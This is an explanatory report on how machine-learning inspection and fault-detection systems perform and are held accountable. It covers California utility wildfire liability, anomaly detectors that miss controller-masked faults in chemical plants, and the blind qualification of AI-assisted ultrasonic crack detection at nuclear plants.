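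Whether Southern California Edison should have removed its line depends partly on whether the line was idle or permanently abandoned. California requires utilities to remove permanently abandoned lines, and Edison executives said they had expected to use this one again. The company defines an idle line as one that is out of service but has a potential future use, and it decides which of its lines fit that description. The regulator's executive director told lawmakers that there was no timeline for removing abandoned lines. Edison's *An Idle Line is Idle* defends leaving idle lines in place, citing the company's inspections and the difficulty of removal.

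After the fire, the company changed how it grounds idle towers, but neither it nor the utilities commission would disclose the details, according to Firehouse's *Changes to Utility Policies Quietly Made after Deadly CA Wildfires*. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison is ordered to assess idle lines* reported that in December 2025 another state agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, ordered Edison to work out which of its idle lines were most likely to start fires and to explain its plans for 355 miles of idle lines in high-risk areas.

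### Who pays for the fire

California makes it unusually easy for property owners to recover losses from a power company. The state constitution requires compensation when a public project takes or damages private property, and courts have applied this to privately owned utilities because they serve the public and can take land for their lines much as a government can. In such a claim, called inverse condemnation, the owner has to show that the utility's equipment was a substantial cause of the damage, but not that the company was careless. Even before prosecutors had decided on charges over the Camp Fire, PG&E assumed it would be held responsible because of the state's liability rules, according to Tellus Venture's *Cal Fire pins Camp Fire blame on PG&E*.

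The quality of the inspection makes almost no difference to these claims. A utility that missed a worn hook despite using the best software available owes a homeowner as much as one that never inspected it. But in a 2019 case about a sewer backup, the California Supreme Court held that the damage must result from a risk inherent in the design, construction or maintenance of the system. Inverse condemnation also covers only property, so the families of people who died generally have to prove negligence or some other wrong.

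Edison faces hundreds of lawsuits over the Eaton fire, including a federal one that seeks more than $40 million (Taxin and Weber, 2026, *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*). The company argues that "ignition is different from spread" and has accused county agencies of sending evacuation warnings too late. This defense may help it most against claims over the deaths, 18 of which were in west Altadena.

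The usual justification for strict liability is that everyone who uses electricity should share the cost of the damage it does. A city that runs its own utility can spread the cost by raising rates, but a private utility needs the commission's permission, which it gets only if it acted as a prudent manager would have, given what it knew or should have known at the time. In 2017 the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge its customers $379 million for fires in 2007, because it had not met this test. Utilities complained that they had to pay even when they were not at fault, and then could not pass the cost on to customers. The complaint has some merit, but the commission had not found San Diego Gas & Electric faultless. If customers always paid, the company's owners would have much less reason to spend money on finding worn hooks.

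The legislature tried to settle the problem with a 2019 law, passed while PG&E was bankrupt. The law created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, half from the utilities' shareholders and half from their customers. It also made the prudent manager test easier to pass. The commission presumes that a utility with a state safety certificate acted reasonably, and the utility has to prove it only if somebody raises serious doubt. In 2025, after the Eaton fire, the legislature provided for up to $18 billion more.

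Suppose a utility's equipment starts a fire that leads to $5 billion in eligible claims, and the utility has no other large fires that year. The utility covers the first $1 billion, largely through insurance, and the fund pays the other $4 billion. The commission then reviews the company's conduct, and if it finds that the company was prudent, the fund bears the $4 billion. Otherwise, shareholders must repay the fund, up to a cap of 20% of the money they have invested in the company's power lines and related equipment. The cap does not apply if the company had no valid safety certificate or showed conscious or willful disregard for people's safety.

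The quality of an inspection system matters most at this review. A utility whose software missed a cracked fitting could defend itself by showing that it had measured the recall, had a reason for its threshold and had people check a sample of the pictures the software passed. If it knew only the precision, it would have trouble explaining why it had never measured the misses. PG&E's span pilot showed that the company's regular drone flights recorded only 38% of the splices on seven lines, so after a future fire PG&E can hardly say it had no reason to doubt them. As of the monitor's May 2026 report, PG&E was still deciding whether to make the span inspections permanent.

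To convict a company of recklessly causing a fire, prosecutors have to show that it knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it, in a way that departed grossly from what a reasonable person would have done. A model's failure to flag one hook would not meet that standard. Prosecutors could meet it if the company had tested the model, learned that it could not recognize worn hooks and kept using it in place of climbing inspections.

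## Fault detection in chemical plants and refineries: which faults learned systems miss

PG&E's software searches photographs for objects whose appearance hardly changes, but many dangerous faults in a refinery or chemical plant are changes in temperature, pressure or flow inside closed steel vessels. Operators have to find these faults in sensor readings. Anomaly detection can only detect a fault that changes the readings, and the plant's control system constantly acts to keep them steady.

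### From normal readings to an alarm

Researchers often compare detectors on a simulated plant called the Tennessee Eastman process, which dates from 1993. Four gases react in it to form two liquid products. Every three minutes the simulation outputs 52 variables, of which 41 are measurements and 11 are valve positions or flow settings that the control system adjusts. Researchers can start any of 21 standard faults at a known moment, which real plants seldom allow.

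Engineers build a detector by training a neural network, often an autoencoder, on readings from a period without known faults. An autoencoder compresses each set of readings into a few numbers and rebuilds the original from them. To do this well, it has to learn how the readings move together, for example that cooling water flow rises shortly after the reactor heats up. Because it rebuilds unfamiliar readings much less accurately than familiar ones, the rebuilding error can serve as a score. For N sensors the score is the average squared error, (1/N) × Σ(x − x̂)², where x is a sensor's actual reading and x̂ is the rebuilt one.

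Next the engineers choose a threshold. In the procedure in *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), they decide the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, say 1%, score a separate set of normal data, and set the threshold at the value that 99% of those scores stay below. This choice uses no fault data, so it controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed faults.

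From then on, the software scores each new set of readings and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. It can catch problems that ordinary alarms miss. If the reactor heats up and the cooling flow does not respond, both readings may still be within their separate limits, but the score rises because the combination is unusual.

Averaging can hide a fault that affects only one sensor, though. Suppose the errors on normal data are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error of 52 sensors is then about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A fault that pushes one sensor off by 3 would stand out on a chart of that sensor alone, but it raises the average by only 9/52, or about 0.17, so the detector would usually miss it.

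### Three faults that most methods barely detect

Zhang (2026), in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, compared eight detectors, including a new one of Zhang's own, on all 21 faults. The training data covered two days of normal operation. Each test ran for another two days, and the fault began after eight hours. The detection rate is the share of readings after the fault began that the detector flagged.

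| Fault | What goes wrong | Detection rate, worst to best of eight | Zhang's detector | Its false-alarm rate before the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The plant loses one feed gas | 99–100% | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| 14 | The reactor's cooling valve sticks | 99–100% | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | The condenser's cooling water changes temperature | 27–100% | 99.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | One feed gas changes temperature | 3–18% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
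| 9 | The same feed's temperature fluctuates | 2–17% | 16.8% | 5.1% |
| 15 | The condenser's cooling valve sticks | 5–22% | 21.9% | 4.5% |

Even the best result for fault 3 is close to useless. The detector flagged about 143 of the 800 readings after the fault began, but at the false-alarm rate it had before the fault, it would have flagged about 103 with nothing wrong. Every detector found fault 14 but none reliably found fault 15, although both are sticking cooling valves.

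In 2010 Bin Shams, Budman and Duever explained in *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques* why faults 3, 9 and 15 are hard to detect. The changes are tiny compared with the normal scatter of the readings, and the control system corrects them. When fault 3 alters the feed temperature, the controller adjusts the flow of cooling water to keep the reactor at its set temperature. The reactor's temperature reading barely changes, and the only evidence of the fault is a very small shift in the cooling flow.

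Bin Shams and colleagues looked for that shift by adding up small deviations over time. After each reading, the running total becomes max(0, old total + reading − normal average − allowance), where the allowance stops ordinary noise from building up. This method found fault 3 after about 127 hours on average, but the standard test ends 40 hours after the fault begins.

Some delay in detecting a small, steady shift is unavoidable, because the shift adds up in proportion to the number of readings, while random noise adds up with the square root of that number. If the shift is a tenth of the normal scatter, the accumulated shift takes 900 readings to reach three times the accumulated noise, or 45 hours at one reading every three minutes.

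Adding up deviations across all the measurements still failed to detect the faults. Bin Shams and colleagues had to use their knowledge of the process to work out which single variable each fault would disturb, which they could do because they already knew the faults. They also found that retuning the controller sped up detection but made the plant run less steadily.

A fault that the controller fully corrects is not a hazard at first, but the correction can use up a safety margin. When a cooler slowly clogs, the controller may keep the temperature steady for months by opening the water valve further. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb. A sticking valve may do no harm until it has to move quickly.

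Many researchers leave the three faults out of their tests. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) omits them on the grounds that the data contain too little information to detect them. Leaving them out would raise the average detection rate of Zhang's detector from 82% to 93%. Omitting them is reasonable when comparing algorithms, but an operator who wants to know how many faults the software will miss needs the lower figure.

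### How design and scoring change the result

Designers can also create blind spots. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 400 simulated runs of normal operation and tested it on 20 faults, including the three difficult ones (3, 9 and 15). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen faulty stretch of data scores higher than a normal one. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Their detector averaged 0.77 but scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on those three faults.

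It also scored only 0.52 on fault 4, a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, which Zhang's detector flagged in 99.9% of readings. The likely reason is that, in preparing the data, Ammar Khodja and colleagues subtracted each sensor's average over the latest 50 readings so that the network would respond to changes instead of levels. A cooling flow that jumps to a new level and stays there would look normal again after two and a half hours. Six of the seven sudden, lasting changes scored 0.70 or less, while most of the random fluctuations scored about 0.9.

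The network also produced weights for the links between sensors, which a vendor might offer to control-room staff to explain an alarm. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared these weights with 22 known physical connections in the plant. None of the network's ten strongest links matched a known connection, whereas a simple correlation between sensors found four. Staff who used the weights to trace the cause of an alarm could easily have searched the wrong equipment.

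Detector rankings depend on how often the test plant is faulty. In Zhang's tests, it was faulty for 40 of every 48 hours. Zhang's detector ranked first, with a combined score for precision and detection of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the runner-up. Zhang's detector flagged 82% of faulty readings and 5.9% of normal ones, while the runner-up flagged 70% and 1.2%. In a plant that is faulty 1% of the time, about 12% of the flags from Zhang's detector would be correct, compared with 37% of the runner-up's. Zhang's detector would also raise about 28 false alarms a day and the runner-up about six, so many control rooms would be better off with the runner-up.

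The leader also raised more false alarms than intended. Zhang set the detector's two thresholds so that about 1% of normal readings would cross each one and at most 2% would cross either. The actual rate was three times that, even though the simulated plant had not changed since the training period.

### Simulated failures in ethylene oxidation

Software can also learn to recognize particular failures, but it needs examples of them. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, studied the reaction of ethylene with oxygen to make ethylene oxide, a flammable gas. If cooling fails, the heat from the reaction speeds it up, and it can run out of control and burst the reactor. Reports on past accidents, including a 2023 release of more than 14 tonnes in the United States, lacked the detailed sensor records the researchers needed.

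They therefore built the process in a commercial simulator. They created each failure by setting one or more variables to random values within a chosen range, such as an unusually low pressure at the gas source, and adding a little noise to the others. They recorded 25 variables at intervals from 2 to 100 seconds afterwards and repeated this 125 times for each failure. The main test used six failures that no single sensor reveals directly, including missing ethylene, a leak before the compressor and a cooling water valve stuck closed. The software had to identify the failure from readings taken six seconds after it began.

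Amblard and colleagues used a symbolic learner, which produces short if-then rules with probabilities attached. They compared it with a neural network, a support vector machine (which draws boundaries between groups of examples) and three methods that combine many decision trees. The table gives the average AUC.

| Variables the software could use | Symbolic rules | Tree methods | Neural network | Support vector machine |
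|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those a real plant would usually measure | 0.92 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| All 25 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| One temperature and one flow | 0.90 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The symbolic learner did best with realistic sensors, but the tree methods overtook it when they could use every variable. The learner did worse than its average on some failures, scoring only 0.82 on the hardest of the six and 0.75 on the hardest when the researchers included ten. The average rose from 0.81 two seconds after the failure to 0.98 after 20 seconds. Oddly, it fell from 0.93 to 0.87 when the researchers increased the number of examples per failure from 10 to 125, so gaps of a few hundredths between methods may not mean much.

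Readable rules have a practical advantage, because an engineer can see when one is fragile. One rule gives a probability of 1 that the cooling water valve is stuck closed if a certain temperature is between 165 and 166°C. In a real plant, a thermometer that read two degrees too low could make this rule fail. A neural network could depend on an equally narrow range without anybody noticing.

The test and training failures came from the same simulator and the same ranges, so the scores show how well the software recognizes the simulator's version of a stuck valve, which may differ from a real one. The researchers included only failures they had thought of and assumed that no two would happen at once. Amblard and colleagues suggest adding made-up "unknown" failures to the training data, which might make the rules less confident in strange conditions. The simulator's equations can also break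 down when a variable goes beyond their limits, so the most extreme conditions may be missing from the data.

### Why real plants are harder

Real plants have few recorded failures, and operators cannot easily combine the records they have. Tan and Hoffmann, who work for the industrial equipment maker ABB, point out in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) that companies adapt each machine to its purpose, so engineers cannot directly pool data even from machines of the same type. An operator with 50 similar pumps may therefore have much less evidence about pump failures than if it could pool the data from all 50.

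Operating conditions also change. A refinery may run a reactor at about 350°C for one type of crude oil and 370°C for another. A detector trained on both periods together may accept 360°C as normal, although that temperature would be a clear warning sign with either oil. Ammar Khodja and colleagues explain that a single model of normal operation must cover everything the plant does, and so ends up detecting only extreme events. If the training data cover only one of the two conditions, every change of crude oil sets off false alarms instead. They propose a separate model of normal operation for each condition, with further rules for moving between them, but they have tested their detector only under fixed conditions.

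Sensors can fail together with the equipment they monitor, or before it, as the level gauge did at Buncefield. Markussen and colleagues warn that people may then do no better than the software, because both rely on the same bad data. A second sensor helps only if it does not share a power supply, a data connection or a blocked pipe with the first.

Finally, staff may raise the threshold to stop false alarms. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and a small fault raises them by one standard deviation. With a threshold that 1% of normal readings exceed, the detector raises about five false alarms a day and flags 9% of faulty readings. Raising the threshold so that only 0.1% of normal readings exceed it cuts false alarms to one every two days, but the detector then flags less than 2% of faulty readings. For a large fault that raises the scores by five standard deviations, the share flagged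 falls only from 99.6% to 97%. Staff notice the drop in false alarms at once, but may not notice the lost sensitivity until a small fault grows into a large one.

The pressure to do this is strong. Tan and Hoffmann claim, without figures, that plant staff will switch software off the first time it gives a false result they cannot explain. "First" is probably an exaggeration, but the alarm flood at the Toledo refinery shows why staff might lose patience.

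### A saving calculated in hindsight

Corrosion failures are common enough for companies to learn from them. Panzarella and Stenta (2025), in *Next Generation RBI Using Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a method for predicting corrosion under insulation, the threat at Refugio. It combines physical equations, expert judgment and inspection data to calculate the probability that equipment will fail, and updates it as new observations arrive. In a pilot on one plant unit, they estimated that the method could have saved about $38 million if the owner had used it from the start, about $20 million by preventing 20 failures and $18 million by targeting inspections better.

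Both men work for EQUITY, the company presenting the method, and the saving is hypothetical. The estimate is convincing only if the model used no information recorded after each failure it is said to predict. An operator would also need to know how many failures the model would have missed, especially since almost half the saving comes from inspecting less.

Panzarella and Stenta also suggest that their approach might have prevented a 2009 explosion at a European ammonia plant, which shut the plant for a year. Corrosion under insulation had weakened an unused bypass pipe. The earlier analysis had used the main pipe's operating temperature for the bypass, which was colder. A better model could have produced the same error from the same temperature.

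### What Norway expects of the operator

Markussen and colleagues argue in a 2024 study for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that the risk of a major accident from wrong software output depends on what people use the output for, whether they can discover the error independently and whether they have time to act. An automatic shutdown with its own pressure sensor works regardless of the learned system's output. A manual override that runs on the same computer as the learned system is not independent, because one computer fault could disable both.

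People are a weak independent check, and safety standards give them little credit as a barrier. Markussen and colleagues cite research showing that the more capable and complex a system becomes, the less able its users are to understand its limits and monitor it reliably. They add that staff who have to catch the system's errors usually need to understand the chemical process deeply more than they need to understand the algorithm. Small deviations are also hard for people to spot, so people are least likely to notice the faults that detectors miss. Markussen and colleagues therefore recommend that the industry look for ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically and independently.

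Responsibility stays with the companies. Havtil's regulations mostly set goals and let companies choose the technical solution, but a company that introduces new technology must draw up criteria for developing, testing and using it. If it follows a standard the regulator recommends, it can normally assume it has complied. If it chooses another method, it must document that the result is at least as good. In 2024 the petroleum industry had no standards of its own for the safe use of AI, so each company had to justify its system on its own. Markussen and colleagues urged companies to write joint guidelines, partly to reduce that burden.

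Havtil's guidance on risk, which they quote, also warns companies not to dismiss an event just because its calculated probability is low. Companies should look for possible surprises, including dangers that others in the organization or industry already know about. Researchers have known for decades that faults like the condenser's sticking valve are nearly invisible to many detectors. An operator could look for similar faults in its own plant by slightly changing a feed temperature or a valve's response in a simulation and checking whether the detector reacts.

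In Britain, the general duties that led to the Buncefield convictions apply whatever technology a company uses. An operator could hardly show that it had met them if it bought a detector without asking which faults the detector would miss.

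## Ultrasonic inspection of nuclear components: qualifying a learned system by blind test

In countries such as the United States and Sweden, an inspection for cracks in a nuclear reactor counts only if the inspectors and their procedures have first passed a test. The inspectors must use those procedures to find cracks in test pieces without knowing where the cracks are. Engineers call this blind qualification. In 2025 a machine learning system passed such a test and was put into use at a Swedish nuclear plant.

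### Why rules gave way to tests

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the code that US nuclear plants follow when they inspect pipes and pressure vessels. The 1970 edition specified which probe angles to use, how to calibrate instruments and which echoes to record. In 2013, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an account of how this approach failed, *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*.

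In 1975 leaking cracks turned up in the pipes of boiling water reactors, and the NRC shut down every US reactor of that type for inspection. Later inspections at Nine Mile Point and other plants missed large cracks that were already leaking. When researchers gave several inspection teams the same test pieces, the teams did much worse than experts had expected. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) then developed an improved procedure and trained teams to use it, but the teams did hardly any better in the next blind test. PNNL's researchers concluded that no written procedure could explain precisely how to tell the echo of a crack from an echo caused by the weld's own shape or structure.

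ASME therefore began to judge inspections by results. Appendix VIII, which it published in 1989, requires a procedure to find every flaw within its scope, and in practice the test may use close to 100 flaws. Judging by results suits a neural network because nobody can write down the criteria it uses to identify a crack either.

Individual inspectors take a shorter test on a mixture of cracked and sound pieces, and pass if they find enough of the cracks and make few enough false calls. Suppose the test contains ten cracks and the pass mark is eight. An inspector who finds 90% of such cracks in the long run will pass 93% of the time. One who finds 70% will pass 38% of the time, and one who finds 50% about 5% of the time. The committee that designed the tests knew that some weak inspectors would pass. Measuring each person's probability of detection with confidence would have required too many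 expensive test pieces, so the committee relied on training to compensate.

Even with the tests, inspections at the North Anna plant missed cracking in a weld, and workers found five cracks while preparing it for a repair.

### What 29 out of 29 proves

Suppose a system finds all 29 flaws in a blind test. If its true probability of detection were 0.90, the probability of this result would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. That is below 5%, so engineers say the result supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Finding all the flaws in a test with 28 would fall just short, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052.

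A test that allows one miss needs many more flaws. If a system detects 90% of flaws, the chance that it misses at most one of n flaws is 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 5% at n = 46.

| Detection rate to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Misses allowed | Flaws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 29 |
| 90% | 1 | 46 |
| 90% | 2 | 61 |
| 95% | 0 | 59 |
| 99% | 0 | 299 |

Even a system with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 flaws in the test, so a vendor with a decent product will usually fail on the first attempt.

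The vendor can then train a new version and try again, which is much easier with software than with people. If ten versions each detect exactly 90% of flaws and the results are independent, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes. The chance is higher if the vendor learns which flaws the earlier versions missed. A regulator should ask how many versions took the test and whether the test pieces were new each time.

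The arithmetic also holds only if each flaw is an independent trial. A hundred scans of one crack are evidence about only that crack, and 29 flaws that a workshop made in the same way may provide little more evidence than one would. Because a network makes the same mistake on similar cracks, it could miss every crack of one kind and still pass a test that includes none of that kind.

### Detection and flaw size

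Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so a single detection rate is a simplification. Engineers usually fit an S-shaped curve to the hits and misses. A common form for the probability of detection is POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀/a)ᵇ), where a is the depth of the crack, a₅₀ is the depth at which the inspection finds half of the cracks, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. An inspection with a₅₀ = 1 mm and b = 3.17 would find about 10% of cracks 0.5 mm deep, 50% of those 1 mm deep and 90% of those 2 mm deep.

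| Crack depth | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 10% |
| 1 mm | 50% |
| 2 mm | 90% |
| 3 mm | 97% |
| 4 mm | 99% |

If all 29 test flaws were 4 mm deep, this inspection would have about a 70% chance of finding every one. Its certificate would then be accurate for 4 mm cracks, although the inspection misses half of the 1 mm cracks. A perfect score also does not show the flaw size at which misses begin. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), whose members include nuclear operators and inspection companies, recommends adding some flaws smaller than the required size to see how much margin a system has.

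That advice comes from ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), which also explains why learned systems need more test flaws than older methods. With a conventional method, engineers can test a few worst cases, such as a small crack at an awkward angle, and argue from the physics of sound that easier cracks will show up too. That argument is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network, which may find a difficult crack and miss an easy one that looks unlike its training examples. ENIQ therefore expects vendors to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning, and suggests treating any flaw type that was scarce in the training data as a worst case.

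### Four miles of data

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for power companies, has run the main trials. They involve inspections of the lid of a pressurized water reactor, where 60 to 80 metal tubes pass through thick steel. Inspectors move an ultrasonic probe over the inside of each tube and look for faint signals from the tips of cracks. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) reports that analysts must review about four miles of data for each lid, and the suspicious part may take up a quarter of an inch. They work around the clock in shifts while the reactor is shut down.

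EPRI's software screens the data and flags regions for an analyst, who still decides whether each one contains a crack. In October 2022 EPRI reported four tests.

| Test | Share of data flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past scans from a US plant where inspections had repeatedly missed or misjudged cracks | 13% | Every cracked region flagged |
| A new lid with 65 tubes | Under 1% | No flaws to find |
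| Field trial at a US plant, 78 tubes | 2% | Same findings as the inspection company |
| Rehearsal of a US qualification test | 13–59% | Every cracked region flagged |

In the field trial, EPRI's team and the plant's regular inspection company analyzed the data in parallel and communicated only through the plant's staff. The EPRI team practiced on data from the previous shutdown. The software flagged about 5% of it, and the analysis took four hours instead of nearly three days. Many of the flags came from a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes, so the team retrained the model on site with three of the plant's files. On the new data, the software cut 4.4 miles of data to 463 feet for the analysts to review, and they needed about four minutes per tube.

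The trial showed a large time saving, but it is weaker evidence about missed cracks. Nobody cut up the tubes to check for cracks, so one that both the software and the inspection company overlooked would have counted as agreement. The test on past scans is stronger evidence, because the software flagged cracks that human inspections had missed.

The on-site retraining also shows a conflict between improving a model and certifying it. EPRI checked the retrained version against benchmark data and found no loss of detection. But a model that has learned to ignore a signal at the ends of the tubes could also ignore a crack there that looks similar. In EPRI's proposed qualification process, the vendor hands over a frozen version, and any later change invalidates the result.

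That process has two stages. The examining body first checks whether the software has flagged every cracked region. If it has missed one, the test ends, because an analyst who sees only flagged regions could never find that crack. Otherwise, a candidate reviews the flagged regions and must meet the usual limits on misses and false calls. EPRI's rehearsal used more than five times the data that a normal procedure qualification requires, and the software flagged all the flaws. It also flagged up to 59% of the data, partly because the test pieces contained so many flaws. The result is less impressive than it sounds, since software that flags more than half the data will catch many flaws by chance.

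### Approval in Sweden, preparation in the United States

On June 3, 2025, the Ringhals plant in Sweden used the software in a qualified inspection. According to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system, Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification. EPRI Journal calls this the first use of AI requiring regulatory approval in a nuclear plant.

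The system passed an open test, on pieces that the inspectors could study beforehand, and then a blind one. The software had to find every flaw in the blind pieces before any analyst could begin. All the analysts who took the test with the software passed. Ringhals had no suitable test pieces of its own, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and the Swedish center examined and approved them. A blind test is blind for the software only if its training data included no scans of the test pieces, so the examiners need access to the list of training files.

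At first, the analysts at Ringhals did not trust the software and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they became confident that it was not missing anything, and in the next inspection they relied on it from the start. A few days of agreement are weak evidence for that confidence, much weaker than the blind test, because real cracks are so rare. If the software caught only 80% of cracks and the first inspection contained three, it would still have found all three about half the time.

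US plants have moved more slowly. According to EPRI (2025), vendors can now develop AI-assisted procedures and submit them for qualification under the ASME code. ASME can also permit alternatives to its rules by publishing a code case. The NRC's (2025) agenda for its annual industry meeting included an ASME update on "AI/ML Actions", and a year later the NRC (2026) listed an industry talk on an AI qualification protocol. Searches found no published code case for AI-assisted ultrasonic analysis.

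US approval would also raise a problem of independence that the Swedish approval mostly avoided. EPRI administers the Appendix VIII tests for US nuclear plants and helped develop the software. If EPRI tested its own system and a certified inspection later missed a crack, the operator could not point to an independent judgment. An outside body would have to run the test or at least choose the flaws.

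### Artificial flaws in the training data

Reactors rarely crack, so developers have few real examples to train on. They use data augmentation to create more from the examples they have. Simple methods shift a scan sideways, change its brightness or add noise. In a more complex method, software takes the echo of a known flaw from one scan, alters it and inserts it into a scan of undamaged metal. EPRI used such "virtual flaws" to train its model for reactor lids. All the flaws in its original data ran along the tubes, so the model learned about cracks running around the tubes entirely from virtual ones.

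*Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* calls augmentation the key to what it describes as superhuman performance in detecting flaws. Augmentation also helped in research for the NRC by Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*. Their networks had AUC scores, where 0.5 is random guessing, of about 0.6 to 0.98 before augmentation, depending on the test, and 0.97 to 0.999 afterward.

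A network trained on artificially inserted flaws may learn the traces of the editing instead of the flaw. An inserted echo may have a slightly sharp edge, or its background noise may not match the surroundings. The network could then find every artificial flaw in test data made the same way but miss real cracks, which lack these traces. Developers can check for this by cutting out signals from flaw-free metal and inserting them by the same method. If the network flags those, it has learned the editing. Developers should also hold back some real cracks for the final test.

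EPRI's rehearsal partly answers the objection. Its test pieces included flaws running around the tube, and the model flagged them all after training only on virtual examples of that type. But people made the flaws in those test pieces too, and a crack that grows over 20 years in hot, pressurized water may reflect sound differently.

Elen and colleagues trained a neural network on scans of a flat steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on a section of pipe with fatigue cracks. The network classified all 128 images of cracks as sound. Its accuracy was still 73%, because it also classified all 352 sound images correctly. The difference between saw cuts and cracks may not have been the only reason it failed, because a network trained on the same plate found 262 of 270 flawed images from another pipe that had both. The 128 images also came from only three cracks, so the test does not measure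 the miss rate precisely.

A low false-call rate does not show that a network is finding cracks, since the network trained on the plate made no false calls while it missed everything. Operators should still investigate a jump in false calls. ENIQ suggests watching the rate as an early warning, on the reasoning that a network given unfamiliar data will make far more false calls before anyone notices a miss. EPRI's past scans fit this reasoning. They came from an inspection setup that was scarce in the training data, and the flag rate rose to 13% while the software still flagged every crack.

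PNNL also tested a commercial system from Trueflaw on welds that join two different metals, which are harder to inspect than the tubes in a reactor lid. The April 2025 version found 37 of 40 flaws, or 92.5%, but the 95% bounds ran from 81% to 99%, so the test did not demonstrate a detection rate of 90%. The system also made about 47 false calls, which were more than half its flags. Elen reported in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version a few months later found every flaw but made more false calls. Finding 40 out of 40 would support a detection rate of at least about 93%, but only if nobody had told the vendor which flaws the earlier version missed.

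### When software marks an area as clean

ENIQ distinguishes four ways to use a learned system. The software may check an analysis a person has already done, highlight suspicious areas while the person reads all the data, select the only areas the person will read (as in EPRI's trials), or do the whole analysis alone. ENIQ concluded that the software needs qualification in every case, even as a second check, because its results can influence the analyst. The 2026 edition of ENIQ's general method, the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing*, now lists the machine learning guidance.

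EPRI is less strict and tells power companies they can use its software as a backup without qualifying it. This is reasonable if the analysts finish and sign their own results before they see the software's output, since the software can then only add to what they found. But analysts who know a backup is coming may read the data less carefully. ENIQ's rule is safer for any plant that has not measured this effect.

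Few measurements show whether analysts miss flaws more often when software has marked the area as clean than when they work alone. The EPRI trials, the Swedish qualification and the PNNL tests did not compare the two. A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose analysts working alone find 90% of flaws, always accept a correct flag, and make mistakes that are independent of the software's.

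| How analysts treat unflagged data | Misses per 1,000 flaws if the software finds 95% | Misses per 1,000 flaws if the software finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No software, analysts read everything | 100 | 100 |
| Read it with full attention | 5 | 20 |
| Skim it and find half of what is there | 25 | 100 |
| Do not look at it | 50 | 200 |

With good software, even an analyst who never looks at the unflagged data misses fewer flaws than one working alone. With mediocre software, skimming the unflagged data removes the benefit, and ignoring it doubles the misses. The result for good software is also too optimistic, because a faint echo is hard for both the software and the analyst.

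An experiment could test how well analysts find flaws that the software misses. Researchers would take scans of test pieces with known flaws, delete some of the software's correct flags and give the scans to analysts who believe the output is unaltered. A second group would read the same scans without software. About 60 flaws in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the detection rate from 90% to 70%. Industry speakers gave a talk on human factors and AI at the NRC's January 2026 meeting, but ASNT's *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm* acknowledges that existing certification schemes were not designed for inspectors who work with such software.

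ENIQ also writes that when people read only the flagged areas, the model takes over responsibility for the rest. That describes how the technical work is divided, but a model cannot explain itself to a regulator or pay damages. Responsibility has to fall on the companies that trained, qualified and approved it, even if the analyst who signed the report is blamed first.

### Flagging the likely misses

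If analysts cannot recheck everything the software passes, they could recheck the results most likely to be wrong. The usual approach is to look for low-confidence results, but a network can miss a defect with very high confidence. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, tried a different approach on photographs of surface defects in small electrical parts.

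For each photograph that the network classifies as sound, the method draws three heat maps, showing the regions that pointed toward "defect", the regions that pointed toward "sound", and all the regions that the network responded to. The third map mostly resembles the "sound" map if the part really is sound, but tends to resemble the "defect" map if the network has overlooked a defect, because the network responded to the damage but did not give it enough weight. The method calculates how far the third map overlaps with each of the others, subtracts one overlap from the other, and sends the photograph to a person if the difference exceeds 0.2. A stronger version first alters every photograph slightly in the direction that raises the network's defect score, which makes faint defects stand out.

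The better of their two networks had passed 881 sound parts and 14 defective ones.

| Version | Missed defects caught | Sound parts sent back | Share of passed parts to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 of 14 | 118 | 14% |
| With altered photographs | 14 of 14 | 631 | 72% |

Dong and colleagues emphasize that the stronger version catches all the missed defects. The basic version is more efficient, however. It rechecks 14% of the passed parts and catches ten of the missed defects, while rechecking a random 14% would catch about two. The stronger version rechecks 72%, and a random 72% would catch about ten, so it gains only four more. If it performed the same way on reactor scans, analysts would have to read almost three-quarters of the data that the software was supposed to spare them.

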